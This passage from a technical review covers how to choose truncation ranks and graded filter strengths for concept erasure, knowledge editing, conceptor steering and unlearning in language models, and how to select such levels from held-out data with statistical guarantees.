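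Protecting directions with a hard constraint cannot reduce the second editor's leakage, because that editor already avoids high-variance directions as far as is worthwhile. With the size penalty, raising the protected rank keeps reducing leakage, but it also reduces the share of the edit that succeeds. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of monotone trade-off when they varied AlphaEdit's cut-off.

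A discrepancy rule for the third editor would protect just enough directions to keep leakage below a limit. With a limit of 0.2, the rule would protect one direction. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would add a second and reduce the edit from 38% to 17% of the required change. Someone has to choose the limit by deciding how much damage to accept, because no measurement of noise can determine it.

The cut-offs in use do not come from a noise estimate either. Lyu and colleagues use a cut-off because no singular values are exactly zero, but this does not explain why the threshold should be 0.01. The image editor *SPEED* (2025) relaxes the cut-off because a large retain set leaves too few free directions for the edit.

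### Why the corner depends on the axes

With no minimum, an analyst might look for a corner on the trade-off curve, as in the L-curve method. Suppose leakage and edit failure are related by y = c/x. On linear axes with the same scale, the sharpest bend is at x = √c. Expressing y as a percentage multiplies its values by 100 and moves the bend to x = 10√c, so the corner is at a different cut-off even though the edits are the same.

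Logarithmic axes remove the dependence on units, but the curve y = c/x then becomes a straight line with no corner. In inverse problems, both axes conventionally show logarithms of lengths or squared lengths, as in *Approaches to the Inverse Fourier Transformation with Limited and Discrete Data* (2025). Editing has no such convention, and analysts could equally well plot the edit success rate, the failure rate or the logarithm of either. *A Structured-Surrogate Double-Model Approach to Regularization Parameter Selection* notes that the corner may be ambiguous or absent even in inverse problems.

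### Editing as regularized least squares

The best argument for applying the rules to editing is that MEMIT already solves a regularized least-squares problem. If x is one row of the weight change, written as a column, and r contains the changes required in the corresponding output, MEMIT minimises

‖K₁ᵀx − r‖² + λxᵀCx,

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys and C is the second-moment matrix of the preserved keys. This is Tikhonov regularization with a penalty that weights some directions more than others. Renaut and colleagues explain that such problems require either a change of variables or a generalized singular value decomposition, depending on whether the penalty is invertible.

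An ordinary SVD analyses one matrix, while the generalized version analyses two together. In editing, it finds directions q that separate both the new keys and the preserved ones, and orders them by the ratio

μ = ‖K₁ᵀq‖² / qᵀCq.

A high ratio means that a change along q has a large effect on the new facts per unit of leakage. When C has full rank, an ordinary SVD of C^{−1/2}K₁ gives the same result, and the ratios are its squared singular values. This ordering makes the analogy much closer, because the editor keeps the directions with large values and drops those with small ones, as in truncated SVD.

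Let ρᵢ be the part of the required change that belongs to the ith direction. Achieving it causes leakage of ρᵢ²/μᵢ, so small ratios amplify leakage in the same way that small singular values amplify noise. If the editor achieves the first k parts and drops the others, the total cost is

Σ_{i>k} ρᵢ² + λ Σ_{i≤k} ρᵢ²/μᵢ.

The first sum is how far the edit falls short, which corresponds to squared bias, and the second is the penalised leakage, which corresponds to variance. This problem has a single loss and a clear cut-off, since adding a direction lowers the loss exactly when μᵢ is greater than λ.

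In the two-dimensional example, suppose the editor changes the facts at (3, −1) and (4, 2) together. The two ratios are 1.31 and 0.19. The first direction mainly moves both outputs the same way, and the second moves them in opposite ways. The least possible leakage is 1.6 if both outputs have to rise by 1, but 10.4 if one has to rise and the other fall, because the keys overlap and the edits conflict. With λ = 1, the cut-off keeps the first direction and drops the second.

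This analysis could help an editor identify groups of facts that are hard to change together. A batch of 100 facts has at most 100 nonzero ratios, even in a layer with 14,336 input coordinates. The analysis also shows why it isn't enough to order directions by the variance of the preserved keys, since the best places to edit also depend on the new keys.

But the cut-off still depends on λ, which sets how much edit success to give up to reduce leakage. In an inverse problem, the noise variance plays this role, and an analyst can estimate it. Editing has no noise from which to estimate λ. Generalized cross-validation cannot supply λ either, because it scores a solution by how well some measurements predict the others. An edit that moves Lower Assam to Romania provides no information about what an unrelated edit should change, so failing to predict one from the other would not be evidence of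 overfitting.

The generalized SVD also has a different purpose from AlphaEdit's cut-off. It determines how many combinations of edits to accept, while the cut-off determines how many directions of existing knowledge to protect. If C measured all the relevant damage, the best number of protected directions under MEMIT's objective would be zero. Yet Liu and colleagues found that adding a projection helped MEMIT withstand 10,000 successive edits. This is probably because the least-squares model omits something, such as knowledge missing from the text sample or damage that accumulates over many updates, which rules derived from the model cannot account for either.

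### Verdict for each rule

The table applies the main rules to the three tasks. "Partly" means that the rule is useful after some change to what it measures.

| Rule | Estimating probe weights | Removal rank | Protected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picard plot | Yes, because the sample size gives a noise level | Partly, by comparing canonical correlations with those from shuffled labels | No, because the required change has no noise plateau |
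| Discrepancy principle | Yes, but it can choose badly if the signal is spread out or very concentrated | Partly, as a test for leftover association | Only in form, with a chosen tolerance instead of noise |
| Unbiased predictive risk | Yes, mainly for accurate predictions | No, because it scores an estimate and ignores collateral damage | No, because there is no noise variance to use |
| Generalized cross-validation | Yes, if the samples are independent | No, because prediction error does not measure erasure | No, because unrelated facts do not predict one another |
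| Balancing principle | Yes, but the result depends on a constant | No, because deletion does not amplify noise | No, because there is no growing noise to compare with |
| Quasi-optimality | Possible, but a small coefficient can stop it early | No, because the size of a step reflects variance, not concept information | No, because a small step does not mean a good edit |
| L-curve | Possible, but with no general guarantee | No, because the two losses have no standard axes | No, for the same reason |

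## Replacing the cut-off with a graded filter

A hard cut-off either keeps or drops each direction entirely. A graded filter keeps a fraction of each direction, called its *filter factor*, which falls smoothly as the eigenvalue gets smaller. The user still has to choose where the factors start to fall. A graded filter works well for protecting directions during an edit. In concept erasure, it is safe when whitening the activations but not when deleting the concept.

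### Tikhonov filter factors

Tikhonov regularization solves Ax = b by minimising

‖Ax − b‖² + μ‖x‖²,

where μ is the strength of the penalty. Along one singular direction, with singular value σ, this expression is (σx − b)² + μx², and its minimum is at x = σb/(σ² + μ). Without the penalty, the solution would be b/σ. The penalty therefore multiplies the solution by

σ²/(σ² + μ) = λ/(λ + μ),

where λ = σ² is the corresponding eigenvalue of AᵀA. This filter factor is close to 1 when λ is much larger than μ, one half when they are equal, and close to 0 when λ is much smaller.

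The table applies both kinds of filter to the earlier inverse problem with five directions and a noise level of 0.02.

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Hard cut-off at 0.005 | Tikhonov, μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01 |

The expected squared error is 0.051 with the Tikhonov filter and 0.063 with the best hard cut-off. The improvement comes from the third direction, where signal and noise are similar in size, so keeping half of it is better than keeping all or none.

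A poor choice of μ still raises the error, to 0.149 when μ is made ten times larger and to 0.178 when it is made ten times smaller. Moving the hard cut-off by the same factors gives errors of 0.085 and 0.493. Grading avoids the largest of these errors, but the hard cut-off does better when both methods keep too little.

### Why grading suits a spectrum with no gap

In a power-law spectrum with an exponent of 1.2, the 1,000th and 1,001st eigenvalues are nearly equal, but a hard cut-off between them treats their directions completely differently. A graded filter with μ equal to the 1,000th eigenvalue gives the two directions factors of 0.5000 and 0.4997.

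A graded filter also changes less from one sample to the next. If two samples give the matrices R and R′, the filters R(R + μI)⁻¹ and R′(R′ + μI)⁻¹ differ by at most ‖R − R′‖/μ, where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. The usual bound for a hard cut-off divides ‖R − R′‖ by the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. At the 1,000th direction, that gap is about 1/830 of the eigenvalue, so the bound is roughly 830 times larger than the graded filter's when μ equals that eigenvalue.

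The drawback is that the factors fall slowly. Going from 0.9 to 0.1 takes an 81-fold drop in the eigenvalue. If μ equals the 100th of 4,096 eigenvalues, the factor is 0.9 at the 16th direction and still 0.1 at about the 620th. The factors add up to about 285 directions because thousands of weak directions each contribute a little.

This sum acts as a rank that need not be a whole number, so choosing μ is effectively choosing a rank. In an inverse problem with noise level δ, if all the true coefficients have the same expected square τ², the best factor is λ/(λ + δ²/τ²), so μ should be δ²/τ², the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. For a weight edit, the user instead has to choose μ according to how much damage they will accept.

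### Conceptors

A *conceptor* is a Tikhonov filter computed from a set of activations. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors to control recurrent neural networks, and Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, apply them to language models. The conceptor is the matrix C that minimises

mean ‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²,

where the mean runs over the activations x and ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C. The first term rewards reproducing the activations and the second keeps C small. If R is the second-moment matrix of the activations, the solution is

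C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

The conceptor C has the same eigenvectors as R, and its filter factors are λ/(λ + α⁻²), where α is called the *aperture*. This corresponds to setting μ = α⁻². A large aperture makes C close to the identity matrix, while a small one lets through only the strongest directions. Like an absolute cut-off, the aperture depends on the scale of the activations. If they all grow tenfold, the aperture must shrink tenfold to give the same conceptor.

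The *quota* is the average of the d filter factors. In the French and German example, the eigenvalues are 40 and 10. With α⁻² = 10, the factors are 0.8 and 0.5, and the quota is 0.65.

Jaeger also defined logical operations on conceptors. NOT C is I − C, and

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹.

A OR B is NOT (NOT A AND NOT B). If A and B have the same eigenvectors, with factors a and b along one of them, then

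AND gives ab/(a + b − ab), and OR gives (a + b − 2ab)/(1 − ab).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, AND gives 0.10 and OR gives 0.90, much as in ordinary logic. But with a = b = 0.5, AND gives 0.33 and OR gives 0.67, so combining a conceptor with itself changes it. OR does this because it adds the two second-moment matrices before filtering, which doubles every eigenvalue when the matrices are identical.

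### Steering with conceptors

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues computed conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression, using 100 pairs of contrasting sentences for each concept. They pooled both sides of each pair, so the sentiment conceptor covers both positive and negative text. To steer a model, they replaced an activation z at one layer with βCz, or with the mixture (1 − β)z + βCz. Both versions keep the concept's directions and weaken the others, which is the opposite of erasure.

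They compared this with two methods that add a fixed vector. Addition uses the mean activation of the concept sentences, and DiffMean subtracts the mean for random sentences from that mean. The score is the share of prompts for which a classifier rated the steered answer higher on the concept than the unsteered one, so 0.5 means no effect. The table gives results on 500 held-out prompts.

| Model | Concept | Conceptor | Addition | DiffMean |
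|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Political leaning | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Depression | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sentiment | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Political leaning | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Depression | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Conceptors clearly worked better for sentiment. The scores of 0.53 and 0.54 are within two standard errors of no effect.

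In an earlier comparison on 50 prompts, conceptors scored 0.70 to 0.82 in most layers of the smaller model, against 0.50 to 0.62 for the additive methods. The comparison gave conceptors an advantage because it used the best setting for each layer, chosen from up to 63 settings for conceptors but only four for each additive method. If no setting had any effect and the settings were independent, the best of 63 would score about 0.67 by chance and the best of four about 0.57.

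The 63 settings combine nine apertures, from 0.001 to 10, with seven values of β. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues therefore chose the aperture by trial and error, over a range that corresponds to μ from 0.01 to a million. The choice of settings mattered a lot. Across those they treated as usable, the version that replaces the activation had a median sentiment score of 0.52 and a best of 0.82.

The conceptor mixture also produced broken text less often than Addition or DiffMean. The researchers counted a setting as degenerate if it more than doubled the average answer length. This happened in 58% of settings for Addition, 30% for DiffMean and 13% for the conceptor mixture. Full conceptor replacement steered more strongly, but 38% of its settings were degenerate.

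The logical operations had modest effects. In one test, the smaller Gemma model chose among four answers to each of 300 questions about social values. The conceptor for "abortion and not LGBTQ rights" raised the average probability of the answer about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the average for LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. Combining the two topics with AND raised the probability of the answer covering both from 0.29 to 0.34. Political leaning and sentiment share fewer directions than those two topics do. Combining them with AND raised the probability of the combined answer from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model did not choose it more often.

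Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also suggest using the quota to choose a layer. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the quota's correlation with probe AUC across layers was between 0.84 and 0.96 on five of six datasets. The share of variance in the top ten directions had a correlation of at most 0.17 on those datasets. In the smaller Gemma model, neither measure was consistently better. Part of the quota's correlation may reflect the length of the activations, because the quota at a fixed aperture rises with length.

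At the aperture of 10 used in this test, the filter factors summed to between 189 and 198 on average, out of a maximum of 200 for 200 sentences. The conceptors were therefore close to hard projections onto the space the sentences spanned. The steering tests compared conceptors to added vectors, so they do not show whether a graded filter works better than a hard projection.

### CURE and RepSelect

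Das Biswas, Roy and Roy (2025), in *CURE*, use a similar filter to remove concepts from image generators. They take the singular value decomposition of the word embeddings for the unwanted concept and compute each direction's share r of the total squared singular values. The filter factor is

f = ar/((a − 1)r + 1),

where a is a strength that the user chooses. Tikhonov regularization applied to the shares, with μ = 1/a, would give ar/(ar + 1). The two formulas nearly agree when r is small, but CURE's factor reaches 1 when one direction has all the energy. For shares of 0.8 and 0.2, CURE gives 0.89 and 0.33 at a = 2, and 0.95 and 0.56 at a = 5.

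Because r is a share, rescaling the embeddings doesn't change the filter. But the filter is weaker when a concept is spread over many directions. If ten directions have equal shares, each factor is only 0.18 at a = 2 and 0.36 at a = 5.

CURE builds one filtered matrix, F, from the unwanted concept and another, K, from the concepts to keep. It then multiplies the generator's text-reading weights by I − F + FK. The FK term restores what the unwanted concept shares with those to keep. Das Biswas and colleagues set a to 2 for artists, objects and people, and to 5 for unsafe content. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, detections of nude body parts fell from 646 to 11, compared with 59 for the next best method. When ten kinds of object were erased in turn, a classifier's recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 1.3% on average, and its accuracy on the other nine rose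 from 78.2% to 79.6%. These are strong results for the whole method, but the comparisons do not isolate the effect of grading.

RepSelect filters the opposite way, because it tries to keep an unlearning update away from directions that other text uses. Sondej and colleagues compute the leading 512 singular directions of a weight gradient. They multiply the update's component along the ith direction by s_min/sᵢ, where sᵢ is that direction's singular value and s_min is the smallest of the 512, and leave the rest of the update unchanged. The version they now recommend uses the squared ratio and computes the singular values from the text to retain.

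The squared version closely resembles the complement of a Tikhonov filter, μ/(λ + μ), if λ = sᵢ² and μ = s_min².

| λ/μ | Complement of Tikhonov | RepSelect, squared | RepSelect, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

When the singular values come from the gradient being filtered, filtering the input side with the original version turns each leading singular value sᵢ into s_min, so all 512 become equal. Filtering the output side as well turns each into s_min²/sᵢ, which reverses their order. Without any filter, the update reached the limit on collateral damage before it achieved unlearning.

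RepSelect still requires choosing how many directions to filter, because that number sets s_min. When the singular values came from the forget text, results changed little between 128 and 1,024 directions. This is some evidence that a graded filter can make the exact number less important.

### A filter weighted by sensitivity

The filters so far depend on how much the activations or gradients vary along each direction. FisherEdit, the weight-editing method that Yang and colleagues propose, instead depends on how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight. Its penalty is

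μ Σ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²,

where Δᵢⱼ is the change to one weight and Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to it. Yang and colleagues estimate F once, from 1,000 MMLU questions.

The penalty allows a separate solution for each row of the weight change. Let G be the sum of kkᵀ over the keys of current and earlier edits, let D be a diagonal matrix with the row's sensitivities, and let e be the row of required output changes. The row of the update is

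eK₁ᵀ(G + μD)⁻¹,

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys. If G were diagonal with entries gⱼ, each weight's change would be gⱼ/(gⱼ + μFⱼ) times its value without the penalty. This is a Tikhonov factor with a different strength for each weight. In general, the same formula holds after rescaling the weights by the square roots of their sensitivities.

In the two-dimensional example, the smallest weight change that raises the output by 1 at the activation (3, −1) is (0.3, −0.1). If the first weight is nine times as sensitive as the second, the change with the lowest weighted penalty is about (0.17, −0.5). This change is larger, but it falls mostly on the less sensitive weight, so the weighted penalty drops from 0.82 to 0.50.

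The next table compares FisherEdit with AlphaEdit after 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | FisherEdit | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 100.0% | 64.2% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | FisherEdit | 99.9% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 75.8% | 72.8% |
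| Olmo 3 7B | FisherEdit | 99.4% | 79.5% | 73.3% |

FisherEdit's average score over the three measures is 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than AlphaEdit's. Part of this lead comes from FisherEdit's weaker penalty. When Yang and colleagues tuned AlphaEdit's penalty strength for each model, the lead fell to between 0.3 and 1.9 points.

The evidence that weighting by sensitivity protects other facts is mixed. In a single run on Llama, FisherEdit's specificity was 3.5 points higher than with a uniform penalty. Removing only the extra protection for the most sensitive 1% of weights lowered specificity from 75.7% to 74.0%. But across three random orderings of the edits, FisherEdit's specificity averaged 73.9% and AlphaEdit's 73.8%. FisherEdit had a clearer advantage in generalisation in those runs, at 92.7% against AlphaEdit's 90.2%.

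FisherEdit was also faster to set up. Its preprocessing took 18 minutes, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit, because it needs no large second-moment matrix. The user must still choose its strength, μ, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.001 throughout.

### Ridge and truncation in LEACE

In LEACE, a graded filter and a hard cut-off have quite different consequences. If some estimated variances are too small, an analyst can apply a graded filter by adding a ridge to the activation covariance Σ and using (Σ + ρI)^{−1/2} as the whitening matrix W, or apply a hard cut-off by discarding the low-variance directions.

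The ridge does not affect how completely LEACE removes the fitted cross-covariance Σxz. Let M be any invertible matrix used in place of W, and let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the column space of MΣxz. Then QMΣxz = MΣxz, so the cross-covariance after erasure is

Σxz − M⁻¹QMΣxz = Σxz − M⁻¹MΣxz = 0.

The ridge changes only the distortion, since the map gives both languages the same mean with any ridge. In the French and German example, a ridge of 10 changes the LEACE output from (0.6x₂, x₂) to (0.43x₂, x₂) and raises the mean squared change from 16 to 16.7. As the ridge grows, the map approaches the orthogonal projection, which also gives both languages the same mean.

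Truncation leaves part of the concept behind. Let the columns of V be the eigenvectors that the analyst keeps. The truncated whitening matrix and its pseudoinverse now multiply to VVᵀ instead of the identity, so the cross-covariance after erasure is

Σxz − VVᵀΣxz = (I − VVᵀ)Σxz.

This is the part of the cross-covariance that lies in the discarded directions. If the analyst keeps only the leading eigenvector in the example, VVᵀ splits the cross-covariance (4, 0) into (2, 2), which LEACE removes, and (2, −2), which remains. The result is the same as deleting the leading eigenvector, and a linear probe can still identify the language every time.

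Truncating only the probe weights b does not cause this problem, because the map still subtracts along the full cross-covariance. Truncating the whitening matrix also shortens the direction that the map subtracts.

Discarding a direction with exactly zero variance is harmless, because its covariance with the label is also zero. But discarding a direction with even a very small variance can cause a problem. Suppose a discarded coordinate is 0.001 for every French input and −0.001 for every German one. Its covariance with the label is only 0.001, but a probe with a weight of 1,000 can predict the language perfectly from it.

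The public LEACE library appears to use the safer option. Nora Belrose, posting as norabelrose (2023), announced in a GitHub thread that it had switched to an optimal linear shrinkage formula, which sets the amount of shrinkage from the data. Shrinking the covariance toward a multiple of the identity matrix is equivalent to adding a ridge here, because a constant factor in the covariance cancels out of the LEACE formula.

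The library's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, gives no shrinkage setting or tolerance for small singular values. Its example checks that all logistic regression weights are below 0.0001 after erasure on synthetic data with 128 coordinates. Real activations may have much smaller variances in some directions, so anyone who needs the exact guarantee should check the tolerance in the code.

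### Weakening a concept does not erase it

Applying a graded filter to the concept directions themselves creates a more basic problem, because a linear probe can undo the scaling. If an eraser multiplies the component along the concept direction by 0.1 instead of 0, a probe can multiply its weight along that direction by ten and make the same predictions. More generally, if an eraser is an invertible linear map, every linear probe on the original activations has an equivalent one on the filtered activations.

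Applying NOT to a conceptor always gives an invertible matrix, because its factors, μ/(λ + μ), never reach zero. In the French and German example with μ = 10, this matrix changes the French activations to (1.7, 0.7) and (1.1, −1.9), and the German ones to the negatives of these. The first coordinate still separates the languages. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues mention earlier work that used NOT to reduce bias in word vectors. The operation may reduce measured bias, but it cannot achieve linear guardedness at any finite aperture.

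A regularized probe may fail to detect information that is still there. If the penalty is on squared weights, a weight ten times as large has a penalty 100 times as large, which can keep the probe from learning the weight it needs.

Whether this matters depends on who uses the activations afterwards. For privacy, or for fairness when someone will train a new classifier, the eraser has to delete the concept directions completely rather than just weaken them.

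In amnesic probing, the later layers stay fixed, so they cannot adapt to the weaker signal. A graded eraser would therefore have some effect, but it would probably understate how much the model relies on the concept. For steering, partial weakening may be what the user wants, because the aim is to change the behaviour of a fixed model.

Unlearning in a model with public weights is closer to the privacy case. CURE's factors stay below 1 whenever the unwanted concept spans more than one direction, so its edit is invertible. Someone with the edited weights could recompute the edit from the same word embeddings and undo it, apart from rounding errors. If the shares were 0.8 and 0.2, the strength was 5 and there were no concepts to keep, they would multiply the most suppressed direction by 21.

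The objection is weak for weight editing, because an editor that protects existing knowledge only needs to keep leakage small. Shrinking an update to a tenth of its size along a protected direction cuts the squared leakage there to 1% of its original value, and later layers are not retrained to amplify what remains.

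## Choosing the level by held-out measurement

The most direct way to choose a removal rank or a protected rank is to try several and measure the results on data not used for fitting. The user first sets a tolerance for residual concept information (or, for an editor, the share of edits that fail) and another for collateral damage. The user then sweeps the level, which is the rank or the strength of a graded filter, and keeps one that meets both tolerances. Unlike generalized cross-validation, which scores prediction error, this approach measures the errors the user wants to limit. The tolerances are still value judgements, but in units the user can understand.

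### A sweep over removal ranks

Saillenfest and Lemberger ran such a sweep with LEOPARD, their nonlinear eraser. The table shows some of their results for erasing gender from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors for biographies. They applied LEOPARD after an orthogonal version of LEACE and used small neural networks as probes.

| Directions removed | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
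| 0 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 18 | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| 168 | 86.3% | 76.7% |
| 318 | 76.2% | 74.7% |
| 418 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| 518 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 618 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 668 | 55.1% | 61.5% |
| 718 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Majority guess | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Their advice is to remove the fewest directions that meet a chosen limit. A 60% limit on gender accuracy requires removing 518 directions. A 55% limit requires removing 718, which lowers profession accuracy by another 16 points. Removing 668 misses the 55% limit by a tenth of a point, less than the variation between training runs, and would keep profession accuracy more than seven points higher than removing 718, so a user should not apply the limit mechanically.

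They also suggest plotting the results and looking for a plateau. Going from 318 to 518 directions lowers gender accuracy by 16.5 points and profession accuracy by 4.6. Going from 618 to 718 lowers gender accuracy by 1.8 points and profession accuracy by 11.4, which is a good reason to stop at about 618.

The choice of rank depends on the purpose of the erasure. The typical gap between how often a classifier recognises men's and women's professions was 0.156 before erasure, 0.104 after removing 418 directions and 0.106 after removing 518. A user who cared only about this gap would have no reason to remove the extra 100 directions.

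Probe accuracy is a safer basis for a limit than the *description length* of the labels, which is the number of bits needed to transmit them with a probe's help. Saillenfest and Lemberger report description length and treat a higher value as better erasure, but a probe that makes overconfident mistakes can raise it greatly. In their collection of tweets, about 160,000 balanced labels would take about 160,000 bits without a probe. After LEACE, the description length was 190,000 bits, yet a probe still predicted the label with 84.5% accuracy.

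### Plateaus and stable directions

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) chose a rank by finding where a score levelled off. Its method erases concepts from an image generator with a low-rank weight change designed to preserve the broader categories they belong to. The score measures how well images of those categories match their prompts, and it was 25.43 at rank one, 26.10 at rank three and 26.21 at rank five. Ranks seven and nine added little, so the paper recommends three or five. Without error bars, it is hard to tell whether five is better than three.

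Another approach keeps only directions that reappear when the data are resampled. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do something similar in Neural FOXP2, which steers a model towards answering in Hindi or Spanish. They estimate the rank in two ways, from the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values and from the effective rank of the differences between matched English and target-language activations, then use the smaller estimate, up to a cap.

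When the singular values follow a smooth power law, this ratio is largest between the first and second, so the rule gives a rank of one whatever the exponent. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their two measures can disagree when the spectrum is shallow, and suggest checking the neighbouring ranks.

They measure stability by drawing bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the data with replacement, and recomputing the subspace for each. If P and P′ project onto two of these subspaces of rank r, their agreement is

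tr(PP′)/r,

which is 1 when the subspaces are identical. They use this score to decide which layers to edit. It would be a poor way to choose the rank by itself, because two random subspaces in d dimensions already have an average agreement of r/d. The score therefore reaches 1 when the subspace includes every direction.

A low score is still a useful warning. In the earlier example of a direction with twice the variance of the noise, each estimate had a squared cosine of 0.6 with the true direction, so two estimates from independent samples would have a squared cosine of only about 0.36 with each other. A high score is weaker evidence, since a direction can be perfectly stable but unrelated to the concept. Saha and colleagues use held-out data to choose the strength of the edit, taking the largest value that keeps task performance and the model's predictions within set limits.

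### Error bars

Suppose an analyst tests a probe on 2,000 inputs, half from each class. At chance, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5/2,000), or 1.1 percentage points, so a result of 51% cannot be distinguished from chance. A result of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 51.8%, so this test cannot show that the true accuracy is below a stricter limit. Detecting a true accuracy of 51% four times out of five would take about 15,000 inputs. If inputs from the same document are related, the analyst can estimate the chance range by permuting labels by whole document.

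Retraining the probe adds more variation. When Saillenfest and Lemberger removed 368 directions from the biographies, the probe's accuracy at predicting gender averaged 72.6% over five runs, with a spread of 2.6 points. The test set had about 100,000 biographies, so sampling error was only 0.14 points. For privacy, the average may understate the risk, because an attacker would keep the most accurate probe.

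Collateral damage is easier to measure with precision, because the analyst can compare the same inputs before and after the intervention. If 60 of 2,000 answers change from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one percentage point, with a standard error of 0.5 points. With two separate test sets of that size and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error would be about 1.3 points. The analyst can then use matched controls to find how much of the loss is specific to the concept.

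### Why the best result in a sweep is too good

Suppose an analyst tries 20 ranks and the probe's true accuracy is 53% at every one. With 2,000 test inputs and independent errors, the lowest of the 20 results would average about 50.9%, which looks like successful erasure. The bias is smaller but still present when all the ranks share the same test inputs. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, point out more generally that minimising a measured error favours settings that happened to do well in the sample.

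Results from Avitan and colleagues show why it is useful to state the tolerance. With their limit of three points of lost control accuracy, MANCE++ brought the probe to chance in 32 of the 39 text settings. It did so in 19 settings with a one-point limit, 34 with five points and 35 with ten. Most of the gain came from raising the limit from one point to three.

Averages over such results can mislead because they leave out the settings where a method exceeds the limit. One variant of MANCE++ can move activations in any direction, not only those in which nearby activations vary. When the limit rose from one point to three, this variant's average remaining probe advantage appeared to worsen from 5.7 to 9.8 points, probably because the average now covered 30 settings instead of 20 and the added ones were harder.

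The bias arises because Avitan and colleagues chose the best round by its test score. They counted a probe as at chance if it scored within 0.5 points of the majority guess. That margin is about half the standard error for their 2,400 test texts and about a sixth of the standard error for their 300 test images. They also had 2,400 validation texts, which they used only to decide when to stop training the probes. Choosing the round on those texts would have avoided most of the bias.

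A three-way split of the data prevents this problem:

- The first part is for fitting the eraser at every level.
- The second part is for choosing the level. The analyst trains new probes on half of it and scores them on the other half.
- The third part is for measuring the chosen level, once.

The probes need separate data because a linear probe trained on the sample used to fit LEACE would learn nothing about the concept, even if much of it remained in new inputs. All the text from one document or author should go into the same part of the data split.

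### Choosing a level with a guarantee

Splitting the data gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen level, but that estimate may exceed the tolerance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to limit the probability of choosing such a level. The user lists the candidate levels and defines a *risk*, such as a probe's accuracy on new inputs. The user then sets a tolerance α for the risk and an acceptable probability of error δ, such as 10%.

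For each level, the method tests the hypothesis that the true risk exceeds α. If each input's loss is between 0 and 1, and the average loss R̂ over n calibration inputs is below α, one valid p-value is

exp(−2n(α − R̂)²).

*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) uses this formula, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With 2,000 inputs, a tolerance of 55% and a measured accuracy of 52%, the formula gives a p-value of 0.027. An exact binomial calculation gives about 0.004, so it can certify more levels from the same data.

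The method then corrects for testing several levels. The Bonferroni correction accepts a level if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of levels. *Fixed-sequence testing* instead tests the levels in an order set in advance, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. With either procedure, the probability that every accepted level meets the tolerance is at least 1 − δ. The user may therefore pick any accepted level, even after reusing the same data to choose. To control both residual information and collateral damage, the method uses the larger of the two p-values at each level.

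The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues works even when the risk does not rise or fall steadily with the level. This suits erasure, where the risk often changes unevenly from one level to the next. The method assumes that the calibration inputs are independent and come from the same distribution as later inputs. The candidate levels, erasers and probes must also be fixed without using the calibration data. The guarantee covers only the probes tested, so it does not limit what a different probe could recover.

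A fixed testing order is awkward with two risks, because testing should start at high removal ranks to limit residual information but at low ranks to limit collateral damage. Pareto Testing uses part of the data to find the levels with the best trade-offs and order them, then tests them on the rest. Farzaneh and Simeone describe other extensions, including tests that stay valid when the analyst checks results as data arrive, and methods that combine a few human labels with many automatic ones.

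### An invented sweep

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst wants to hide a balanced two-class concept from a neural-network probe, and will tolerate a probe accuracy of up to 55% and a loss of up to two percentage points in task accuracy. The analyst fits erasers at six ranks, trains a probe for each on separate data, and measures probe accuracy and task-accuracy loss on another 2,000 inputs. The p-values come from a binomial test for the probe and a normal approximation for the task.

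| Directions removed | Probe accuracy | p-value for probe | Task accuracy lost | p-value for task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | above 0.99 | 0.2 points | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 57.0% | 0.97 | 0.3 points | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 53.0% | 0.04 | 0.5 points | below 0.001 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.001 | 0.8 points | 0.007 |
| 16 | 50.7% | below 0.001 | 1.6 points | 0.25 |
| 32 | 50.9% | below 0.001 | 3.7 points | 0.99 |

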